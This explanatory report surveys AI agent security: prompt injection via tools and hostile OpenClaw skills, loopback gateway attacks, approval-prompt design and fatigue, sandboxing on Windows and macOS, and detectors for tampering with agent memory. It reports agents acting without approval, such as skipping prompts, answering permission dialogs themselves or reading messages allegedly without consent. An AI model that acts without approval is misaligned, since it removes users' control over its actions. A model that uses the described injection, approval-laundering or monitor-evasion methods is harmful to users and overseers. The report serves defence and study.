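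Apps could not use sampling in ChatGPT in May 2026. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's software could send sampling requests, but OpenAI's servers always returned an error, so the researchers couldn't test whether the requests were a risk in practice.

### OpenClaw's add-ons

OpenClaw shows the risk of letting an agent with broad access accept add-ons from almost anyone. The agent can read its owner's files, run commands, and use their email and other accounts. Its add-ons, called skills, are written instructions for a type of task and can include programs.

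VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. By early March, the number found in ClawHub, OpenClaw's community marketplace, had passed 1,000, according to Privacy Guides' *“ClawJacked” Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026). The most downloaded skill was malware that stole cryptocurrency, so a high download count did not show that a skill was safe. The known malicious skills may have been a small share of the total, since marketplaces were offering over a million skills by May.

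Pirch and colleagues ran sixteen attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All sixteen worked on OpenClaw. Five of them started from a hostile skill, which could:

- add its own commands to a tool call
- download and run new code
- read another skill's private log
- write to the agent's memory
- avoid detection by the agent's security audit.

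The same five attacks worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. None worked on IronClaw, a version rewritten mainly for security. IronClaw blocked the first attack, and the other four failed because it lacked the features they needed.

Writing to memory is the skill attack closest to what the ChatGPT study describes, because the agent reads its memory at the start of later tasks. A skill that runs once could still influence the agent's behavior after the agent's owner has removed the skill.

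OpenClaw's own code has also had many flaws. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 OpenClaw entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities between the agent's release in November 2025 and May 2026, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. OpenClaw is one of the most popular projects on GitHub, so it attracts far more scrutiny than most agents, and a less popular agent with fewer entries isn't necessarily safer.

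The count also leaves out much of the danger from add-ons. In July 2026, GitLab's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (2026) restated OpenClaw's policy that installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval rule. A hostile plugin that uses only the powers OpenClaw gives it would not count as a flaw. OpenAI's bounty rules affected the ChatGPT study in a similar way, by excluding harm from an app that the user had chosen to connect.

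### Why a local port is not a trust boundary

An attacker who can send commands directly to an agent doesn't need to insert text into its context. OpenClaw receives commands through a gateway, a program that listens on a network port. By default, the gateway uses the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach directly. OpenClaw's developers trusted local connections more and relaxed several checks for them.

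A web page also runs code on the user's machine. Browsers place many restrictions on that code, but they allow it to open a type of connection called a WebSocket to a local port. The connection then reaches the gateway from the user's own computer.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026) describes a serious flaw in OpenClaw's gateway. The gateway did not check which website some connections came from, and it did not limit wrong passwords from local connections, so a web page could keep guessing. The user normally has to confirm new devices, but the gateway silently approved those that connected locally.

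The attack worked only if the user opened a malicious page and the gateway's password was weak enough to guess. A successful attacker could control the agent with its operator's powers. The advisory calls the problem "serious, but conditional" and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 5.7 on a newer one. It doesn't report any use of the flaw against real users.

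OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 26 February 2026, less than 24 hours after they learned of the problem, according to The Hacker News (2026). The gateway now checks where browser connections come from, limits their password attempts and no longer approves their devices silently.

The loopback address shows that a connection started on the same machine, but not which program or website started it. Android's permission checks don't have this weakness because they rely on each app's user ID. A gateway on a port has to verify the caller's identity itself, with a password, key or other proof, and check local callers as strictly as remote ones.

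The same assumption caused two other OpenClaw flaws. An earlier one let an attacker steal the gateway's access token when the user clicked a link, then change the agent's security settings. GitLab notes that this worked even if the gateway listened only on the loopback address, because the user's browser made the connection to the attacker. In March, GitHub Advisory Database's *Untrusted web origins can obtain authenticated operator.admin access in trusted-proxy mode* (2026) described a third flaw that let websites get administrator access under one configuration.

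An agent can avoid the problem by not opening a port. When Origin listed the connectors on a Windows preview machine in March 2026, the entry for File Explorer showed that the connector exchanged data with the Windows proxy through standard input and output, a direct link between two programs that a web page cannot connect to.

### Microsoft's five requirements

In May 2025, about seven weeks after Invariant Labs' disclosure, Microsoft announced five requirements for MCP servers to be listed in the Windows registry. It said the requirements would prevent "classes of attack like tool poisoning", but that they might change and that its first private preview might not enforce every control. The table compares the requirements with the attacks above and with Microsoft's prerelease documentation.

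| Requirement | Attack it addresses | What it leaves | Enforcement in the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Impostors and altered copies; Microsoft can also revoke a server it finds to be harmful | A developer who signs a hostile server | Not listed separately among the conditions for containment |
| Tool definitions that can't change while the server runs | Descriptions that turn hostile after approval | Descriptions that were hostile from the start, shadowing and hostile results | Required for packaged local servers; Windows compares the tools with a declared list |
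| Security testing of interfaces | Programming errors, such as running commands hidden in an input | Tools that work as their hostile developer intended | Not listed among the conditions for containment |
| Package identity | Confusion about which server is running | Text whose author the system can't identify | Required for containment |
| Declared privileges | A server that reaches files it doesn't need | An agent that misuses its own access, or another server's | Partly: servers declare the folders they want, but approval covers more than one server |

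The rule on fixed definitions is the most direct answer to Invariant Labs. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires that a server not change its tools, their descriptions or their input and output formats while it runs. The server loses its default status if any of these differ from what it declared. This prevents a silent change on the developer's server, but the developer can still publish a new version with a new description and a matching declaration, and the user may not read the new description any more carefully than the old one.

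Signing may be better enforced than the table suggests, since Windows normally requires a signature before it installs a packaged app. The published conditions do not indicate who would do the interface testing or which tests a server would have to pass.

The rule on privileges has a larger gap. A contained server can't read the user's files by default, and must declare which folders it needs. But according to Microsoft, when the user grants access, the permission goes to the host, the app through which the user works with the agent, and every server the host uses gets the same access. If a user has connected a photo organiser and a hostile calculator, and lets the photo organiser read their pictures, the calculator can read them too. It could also upload them, because contained servers can reach the internet. In May 2025, Microsoft had promised that users would approve each pairing of client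 and tool, with finer control over individual resources.

Remote servers are even harder to cover because their code runs on someone else's computer, where Windows can't inspect or contain it. Microsoft still allows them in the registry. In Origin's listing, the entry for a remote test server was little more than a web address and had no list of tools, while the entry for File Explorer included one. This suggests that, at least in March 2026, Windows did not apply the same rule on fixed definitions to remote servers.

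Developers can also avoid the requirements during testing. A Windows setting reduces the protections and allows servers without package identity, and agents can connect directly to unregistered servers.

Even full enforcement would not have stopped the attack on the hotel app. The attractions app could carry a valid signature, have a package identity, pass a test of its interfaces and keep its tool definitions unchanged. It would not need access to the user's files. Windows could identify the server that supplied the text about Osaka, and Microsoft could revoke that server, but only after someone had discovered the attack. The proxy would have no reason to block the agent's request for a hotel search in Osaka, because a known agent would be calling an approved tool with an ordinary city name.

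## When does asking the user for approval help?

Asking the user for approval can catch mistakes that permission checks miss. For example, a user who is going to Tokyo could refuse an agent's hotel search in Osaka if a prompt showed the city before the search ran. Approval doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the detail that is wrong, or if the user has approved so many prompts that they no longer read them.

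### How Apple decides when to ask

Apple's system is designed to limit approval prompts to risky calls. At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple explained the process for an intent that deletes photos.

1. The developer's intent automatically inherits the risk rating, or risk metadata, of Apple's schema for deleting photos.
2. Siri's model chooses the intent while working on a request.
3. Before the app's code runs, the system combines the risk metadata with the current system state to assess the overall risk.
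4. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm.
5. If the user agrees, the system runs the intent. If the user refuses, the app's code never runs.

Besides deletion, Apple treats sending data out and changing shared content as potentially risky. The model chooses the action, but a separate component decides whether to ask the user for approval, so an injection that misleads the model doesn't automatically remove the approval request.

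The same call may need approval in one context and not in another. Apple gives the example of a timer whose label can carry an instruction into a later task. Asking about every timer would be a nuisance, but Apple considers never asking unsafe. A call to set a five-minute timer almost certainly reflects what the user wants if they just requested one, but the label may contain a stranger's words if the agent has just read that stranger's post.

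Apple doesn't list what the system state includes, but it mentions the danger of sending data from a "poisoned context", so the system presumably considers whether the agent has read outside text. If reading any email triggered a prompt, the user would have to confirm the recipe task every time, but with a much higher threshold, an injection in the email might get through. Apple gives no figures for how often users see a prompt.

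A developer who builds a separate agent with Apple's Foundation Models framework has to write the confirmation prompts. The framework runs the developer's code each time the model requests a tool, and the tool doesn't run if that code reports an error. In Apple's example, the code asks the user about tea orders and lets every other call through. This is easy to audit because all the rules are in one place, but if a developer adds a risky tool and forgets to update the rules, the tool runs without the user's approval.

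A record of Siri's actions would help a user who approved an action by mistake find out what it did. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether Apple keeps such a record and whether an app could show it to its user. An Apple engineer suggested asking in a different forum.

### Approval on a locked phone

People can use Siri without unlocking their device, so a thief could ask it to delete photos and then confirm the deletion. Apple therefore requires the user to unlock the device before risky actions. Each schema has a default authentication policy that depends on how sensitive the action and its data are.

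Developers can make a schema's policy stricter but not weaker. If a developer tries to let a photo-deleting intent run on a locked phone, the build fails in Apple's development tools with a message showing the minimum policy allowed. For intents without a schema, developers choose the policy themselves.

Unlocking the phone indicates that its owner is present, but not that the owner wants a particular API call. An injection can take effect while the owner is using the unlocked phone, so authenticating the owner doesn't replace asking them to confirm the call.

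### What Windows asks

In May 2025, Microsoft planned to have users approve each client's use of each tool. A user could then have allowed one agent to search their email but not send messages, while denying a second agent both permissions.

By December 2025, the Windows preview let users choose how each agent could access their files. Microsoft offered three options, which apply to six personal folders together:

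- **Allow always:** the agent can use the folders whenever it needs them.
- **Ask every time:** Windows prompts the user when the agent needs access.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses the request.

Windows asks for consent by default. It also asks before letting an agent run connectors in its separate workspace. The user can manage connectors on the agent's settings page.

These choices let someone trust one agent more than another, but they cover what an agent can access, whereas Apple's prompts are about its actions. A user who chooses "Allow always" so that an agent can sort their holiday photos won't see another file prompt if a hostile web page later tricks the same agent into opening their tax records.

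Microsoft's stated goals go further. It wants users to approve every request for their data and every action, and to be able to review an agent's plan before the agent starts. Taken literally, the first goal would produce many prompts.

### Approving an agent, a tool, a call or a plan

The level at which a system asks determines what the user can judge.

| What the user approves | What the user learns | What the user still doesn't know |
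|---|---|---|
| An agent, such as Gemini for the email app | Which company's software gets access | Which functions it will call, and why |
| A tool, such as hotel search | What kind of action the agent may take | The values in later calls |
| A single call, such as a hotel search in Osaka | The action and, if the prompt shows them, its values | Where the values came from, and what else the app will do |
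| A whole plan, such as finding a recipe and updating a list | The intended steps and their order | What the agent will read on the way, and whether it will then change the plan |

Approving an agent or a tool saves effort because one decision covers many calls, but the user decides before the hostile text arrives. A prompt for a single call appears late enough to show the user "Osaka". Approving a plan would catch an unexpected step, provided the system asks again when the agent departs from the plan. It would not catch the agent adding forty lemons instead of four, because adding lemons was part of the plan.

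The timing of approval also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents most often worked through a task on their own and left the user to inspect the result. Inspecting the result is adequate for a shopping list, which the user can correct, but too late for an email the agent has already sent.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to rely on automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

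The "Needs approval" setting did not always produce a prompt. With it selected, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred consent from the user's request. The inference may have been reasonable, but users could not turn the reviewer off without giving up the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and the agent still had that permission if they returned to the session.

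### Effects the user did not see

An approval prompt can show the exact call an agent wants to make but leave out what that call will trigger. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in coding agents. In one case, an agent asked for approval to install a software project's components, and the prompt showed the exact command. The installation then started a script specified by the project, which wrote a file that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

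Nothing in that case was malicious, and the command would have done the same thing if a person had typed it. But an attacker who can alter the project's files could hide a harmful effect behind a command that people routinely approve.

The researchers compared 111 approval records with traces of what happened afterwards, using six broad classes of effect, such as changing files or using the network. Forty records left out at least one class. General knowledge of what the commands do would have reduced this number to 17, and reading the project's files before the decision would have reduced it to 13. For 11 runs on public software projects, the corresponding figures were 10, 2 and 0. Most of the missing information was therefore available before the user had to decide.

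Zhang and colleagues then built a tool that reads those files and adds the predicted effects to the approval record. They tested it on 18 new workflows, of which 17 ran. The number of undisclosed effects fell from 10 to 3, but the accompanying policy triggered an extra approval request in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of those 17, the command alone already made every class of effect clear. A more selective rule, tried afterwards on the same data, triggered a request in only seven cases but missed two of the seven in which the command alone had left something out.

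The study shows that approval records are often incomplete, but it does not show that attackers have exploited the gaps. Thirty of the 40 incomplete records came from purpose-built test cases. The researchers could not document the whole chain from a particular permission to the extra effect for any of the 40.

They did not test AppFunctions, App Intents or Windows connectors, but the same gap could exist there. An approval prompt can describe a call that adds an item to a shopping list, but the app's developer decides what the code does, and it could also send the item to an advertiser. Apple's risk metadata might not reveal this, because it describes the type of action, not each developer's code. The sandbox would still limit what the app could reach.

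### How carefully do people read the prompts?

Phone users ignored permission requests long before agents existed. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and a 2012 study led by Adrienne Porter Felt found that few users paid attention to the list or understood it.

People who use coding agents see far more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. A better measure is how often people stop dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, as reported by the website Hyrax, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

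Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the decline within a session is the most direct evidence here of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since people missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

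Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

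However, about 77% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This supports Apple's decision to concentrate prompts on risky actions, although people may overstate how careful they are.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect on the files. Users who don't approve each action may still supervise the agent in other ways. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work alone more often but also interrupt it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting works for a long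 coding task, but a user has little chance to interrupt a single function call that sends a message.

No prompt helps if the agent can answer it, as MobiBound's agents did when they accepted permission dialogs.

### Do rare, specific prompts work better?

The usual reply to these findings is that the prompts were bad. If a system asked only about calls that mattered and showed what each one would do, people might read the prompts and refuse the harmful calls. There is better evidence for showing more detail than for asking less often.

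*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. In its main example, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and then ask the user for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user needs to know what is in the file.

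Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
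| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing the real values seems to have helped, and also showing the user's own instructions and the history seems to have helped further. The final rearrangement lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

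The setting was also unusually favourable. Half the requests were harmful, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert, and they made only a dozen decisions. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with the plain prompt.

Evidence on asking less often is weaker. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that fewer prompts would help, but it doesn't show that people who see few prompts make good decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport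 lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and blocked 60% of the seven that the user hadn't requested. A second group was asked about only ten actions, because a model had already approved eight that the task required. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half didn't make people noticeably stricter, but the session lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop.

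A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which left most decisions until later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. The study doesn't establish why, but setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

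People approved many actions they hadn't requested, even though these prompts described each one in plain language, including the recipient or amount. But the assistant chose these actions itself, without being attacked, and people may have welcomed some of them. In the first group, for example, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Also, nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

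Interrupting people seems to work best when they can check the problem quickly. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything unusual after seeing a general warning at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious output. With the alert, the rate rose from about 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from about 9% to 15% for an email task, which took more effort to check. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the exact rates are unreliable.

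People who saw an alert but still missed the attack often trusted the system more afterwards, because they took the alert as a sign that the system was protecting them. An occasional, well-designed prompt could therefore make users less suspicious of calls that don't trigger one.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that no production system had adopted risk-based prompting, although it was the only approach that seemed likely to provide both fewer prompts and strong security. Apple presented its version a month later. To test whether it works, researchers would need to measure how often the system asks for approval and how often users refuse a harmful call after weeks of ordinary use.

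Systems could also make careless approval harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction to approvals and monitoring for low-quality ones. An employer might use these measures for staff who supervise agents all day, but a phone owner who just wants a shopping list would probably switch them off.

For the refund in the MobiBound study, a useful prompt might be "Send your bank balance to the shopping app?" Most people could answer that without inspecting a log. But the system can write this prompt only if it can identify the banking app as the source of the number in the text field.

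## How much damage do separate accounts and sandboxes prevent?

Some harmful calls will get past both the model and the user. Containment limits the damage by running an agent or tool in a separate account, session or sandbox, so an attacker who misleads it can reach only part of the user's data. This matters most on Windows and the Mac, where an ordinary desktop program can reach far more than a phone app.

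### A separate account and session on Windows

In Microsoft's preview, each agent has its own Windows account, which determines the files and settings it can use. The agent works in an agent workspace, a second session alongside the user's. A session is the environment Windows creates when an account signs in, with its own desktop and running programs, so an agent can fill in a spreadsheet while the user writes a letter. Microsoft chose this design partly because it is usually more efficient than a full virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer.

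As of December 2025, only an administrator could turn on the preview, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the PC. The agent's account has limited access to the user's profile, the directory that holds their files and settings. With consent, it can read and write in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. It needs no consent to use folders that every signed-in account can open, or apps installed for all users. Such apps may be most of those on a family PC, but an email program would presumably open without the user's mailbox, because the mailbox settings are in the user's profile.

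By default, Windows also uses an agent session to run the MCP servers in its registry of agent connectors. Microsoft's preview documentation lists what a server can and can't do in that session.

| A contained server can't | A contained server can |
|---|---|
| Open the user's files without permission | Open certain user files once the user agrees |
| Reach the user's settings or stored credentials | Read and change the agent account's own files and settings |
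| Reach the apps and windows the user is working in | Run programs in the agent's session |
| Run programs that modify the user's session | Connect to the internet |

These limits would stop a hostile server from stealing saved passwords directly. They would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, because the agent read the user's private keys and passed them to the hostile server. Containing Cursor itself would probably have protected the keys, which people usually keep outside the six folders, but it would not protect a list of passwords saved in Documents if the user had given the agent access to that folder.

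### One permission for every server

Windows gives file permission to the host app and not to each server, so a hostile calculator server can open photos that the user meant to share only with a photo organiser. The calculator's developer doesn't have to declare a folder, so Windows doesn't ask the user to approve the calculator's access.

On Windows, when the user grants one server access to a folder, every other server in the same host can reach that folder too. A hostile server therefore gains access to each folder approved for an honest one, and a newly added server gets everything the user has already approved for that host. IPC Inspection, the defence that Felt and colleagues designed for Android, did the opposite by reducing an app's permissions to those its caller also had.

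Microsoft says that giving one agent access does not automatically give it to other agents. A user could therefore keep untrusted servers in a separate host app, but would have to know about this rule first.

Giving each server its own permission would not completely solve the problem, because the organiser's results enter the agent's context and a misled model could pass them to the calculator. But the data would then have to travel in a tool call, which the Windows proxy logs, whereas a server that opens the files itself doesn't need such a call.

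### Servers that run outside containment

To run contained, a server must be a Windows executable with package identity and a declared list of tools. Servers in the simpler MCP bundle format can't run contained. The test setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors" lets these bundled servers run with more access, but packaged servers stay contained in the preview.

Some honest developers have a reason to avoid containment. If a tool needs to work in the user's own session, Microsoft tells its developer to distribute it as an unpackaged application. People who install it then have to accept weaker protection, and a hostile developer could ask them to do the same with a plausible explanation.

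### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) introduced a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy that defines what an agent may access, and Windows enforces it while the agent runs. The same policy can apply to several kinds of isolation, so the developer doesn't have to handle the details of each.

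**Process isolation** runs the agent, or code it has written, in a restricted process within the user's own environment. The policy can limit which files the process can access and which network domains it can contact. The network limits are an important addition to the contained servers' rules, because an agent that can read a file but can't contact an attacker's website has fewer ways to leak it.

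Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and session, as the agent workspace does. This keeps the agent away from the user's clipboard, desktop, and keyboard and mouse input. It suits longer tasks that run while the user does something else.

| Part of the system | Stage on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Process isolation | Early preview due shortly after the announcement; GitHub's command-line coding agent had already adopted it |
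| Session isolation | Early preview due at the same time, at first only for sessions without an interactive desktop |
| Micro-VMs | Planned |
| Linux containers | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on a cloud PC | Generally available, but not yet connected to MXC |

Micro-VMs are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. In the other two kinds of isolation, the agent shares a kernel with the user's programs, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent escape. To escape a micro-VM, the agent would also have to get past the hypervisor, the layer that keeps virtual machines apart. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

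A cloud PC isolates the agent from the user's files even further. But an agent that has signed in to the user's email can forward messages from any computer.

MXC's protection also depends on who writes the policy. An honest developer can use it to limit the damage if someone misleads their agent, but a hostile developer could write a policy that allows everything. Companies can use Microsoft's management tools to require MXC and set their own file rules. Home users usually have no administrator to do this, so they will probably rely on the developer's policy.

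### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Mac apps normally need the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Full Disk Access is a single permission that bypasses most of these controls, mainly so that backup apps can copy everything.

A permission granted to an app is a clear case of ambient authority, since it covers everything the app does. An agent may hold the same permission as a backup app, but the backup app does much the same thing every night, while the agent's next action depends on what it has just read.

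Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, points out that iPhone users who agree to every request still can't give another company's app access to their email or iMessages. A Mac user who does the same gives the app access to almost everything on the startup drive, and may wrongly assume that Apple protects them as it does on the phone.

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would allow Full Disk Access only after "very explicit user action". It said some developers were using this access to expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding what they had allowed. Apple said this also put people who had written to those users at risk. It expects the danger to grow as agents become more capable and autonomous.

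The notice named no products. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) linked it to always-on agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) thinks Apple was responding to the journalist Jason Aten, who claimed that Muse had read and uploaded his messages without permission. Meta says Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten says he declined the connector but later found it switched on.

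Heer finds the account confusing, and it's still unclear what happened. But macOS enforces the Full Disk Access safeguard, whereas the connector is a setting within Muse, so the user has to trust Meta's software to respect it.

### The new controls in macOS 27.3

Apple released the first new controls in the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default is now to select particular folders. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), a user who asks for full access instead has to approve each type of data separately, turn on the permission, enter their password and confirm the change. A red warning sign then stays beside the app in the settings.

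Apple also split a second broad permission, which had let apps control the whole Mac, into one for assistive technologies and one for apps that automate tasks. The user can choose which apps an automating app may control. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) gives the example of allowing access to Mail but not Messages. If the user bypasses these limits, the automating app can see every window and record every keystroke, according to an Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

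These controls could prevent a dispute like Aten's. If the user gave Muse access to some folders but not to the messages, macOS would block Muse from opening the messages, whatever Muse's own settings allowed. However, permissions users granted before the update remain in effect, so someone who has already given an agent Full Disk Access stays exposed unless they notice a warning and change the setting.

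Tsai also identifies two gaps in the November beta. Apps couldn't tell macOS which folders they needed or find out which ones the user had chosen, so developers had to explain the settings themselves. There was no read-only option, so an agent that only needed to search a folder could also change or delete its contents.

The third beta seems to close the first gap. Its new Private Folders feature lets apps request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access, according to Cult of Mac's *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (2026). *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 6 December 2026) reports that the prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could access. A figure such as 40,000 emails should show users how much access they are granting more clearly than a folder's name does.

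Apple's own assistant, Siri, doesn't go through the same process. Viticci has some sympathy with critics who say that Siri has comparable access but doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. This exemption gives Apple a commercial advantage, and it means the new controls don't limit the damage if someone manipulates Siri. Viticci still considers the new system better and more flexible than the old one, because users who want to give an agent full access can do so.

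### What containment can't decide

A container limits what an agent can reach, but within those limits it has no way to block only the calls the user doesn't want. In the recipe example, the agent needs to search the user's email. If the container also lets it send email, the agent can follow the instructions in Lisa's hostile text and forward private messages.

The table applies this to attacks from earlier sections. The assessments follow from how containment works and are not test results.

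| Attack | What containing the agent would change |
|---|---|
| A tool description leads Cursor to steal private keys | Stops the theft if the keys are outside the folders the agent can open |
| A flaw lets a hostile server make OpenClaw attach local files to messages | Limits the theft to files that OpenClaw's account can read |
| A web page guesses the password to OpenClaw's gateway | Doesn't prevent the takeover, but limits what the attacker can reach afterwards |
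| A shopping app demands the user's bank balance before showing a refund | Little, if the agent may use both apps |
| One app's message changes a hotel search from Tokyo to Osaka | Nothing, because the search is an ordinary call to an approved app |

In Pirch and colleagues' tests, NemoClaw's protective wrapper stopped none of the five hostile-skill attacks, which is consistent with this. They recorded whether each attack worked, not how much damage it could do, so the wrapper may still have reduced the harm.

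### When the agent's own files are the target

Containment helps least when an attacker wants to change something the agent must also be able to change. Agents keep memories, instructions and settings in files, and a hostile entry in those files can influence every later task.

A permission database poses a similar danger but is easier to protect. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who found that Apple had moved the database of the user's privacy permissions in macOS 27, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it. Apple could block such changes because ordinary apps have no good reason to make them, whereas an agent often has good reason to update its own memory.

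In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well operating-system defences protect these files, which they call the agent's self-state. They assumed that hostile text had already misled the agent. The attacker had no direct access to the computer, and the agent had no access to the defences.

Their argument concerns what a check can see. Let π(*x*) be the information a check receives about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file, the type of change and its size. If an attack *a* and a legitimate update *l* look the same, then

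π(*a*) = π(*l*)

and the check must allow both or block both. This applies only to checks limited to that information. One that also knew the user's task or could read the new text might tell the two apart.

The experiments used a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux, with tasks in coding, research, system operations and general assistance. In 35 of the 55 attacks, a model read hostile text and made a lasting change to its own files. In the other 20, the researchers ran the harmful operation directly under the agent's account.

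The first experiment tested protections for a memory file against six ways of changing or removing it. Making the file read-only blocked three of these methods if the agent's account owned the file, and four if the administrator owned it. Replacing or deleting the file still worked, because both depend on the folder's permissions. Three stronger protections blocked all six methods, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

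The researchers then tested whether monitoring could detect the attacks. They measured false alarms in 60 normal sessions, 32 of which included legitimate changes to the agent's files.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changes to protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
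| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each type of work | Unusual size or timing of a change | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Patterns learned from earlier changes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The denominators differ because some detectors couldn't assess every run. AIDE flagged all 32 normal sessions in which the agent changed its own files and none of the other 28, so it was detecting file changes rather than attacks. STIDE caught every attack but also flagged nearly every normal session.

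Even the decision tree's false-alarm rate of 5% would be a problem in everyday use. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack of a kind the tree can assess, only about one alarm in 78 would be real at the measured rates, and the tree would miss about a third of the attacks.

Backups worked better, as long as the agent couldn't reach them. In one test, protected copies restored the files exactly after all eight attacks. When the backups were under the same account as the agent, an attack that also destroyed them left nothing to restore.

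Restoring a backup also discards any legitimate changes the agent has made since. The size of this loss depends on the work, because the average number of files or other items changed per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across the four types of task. Someone also has to choose a backup from before the attack, which is difficult if the hostile entry went unnoticed for weeks.

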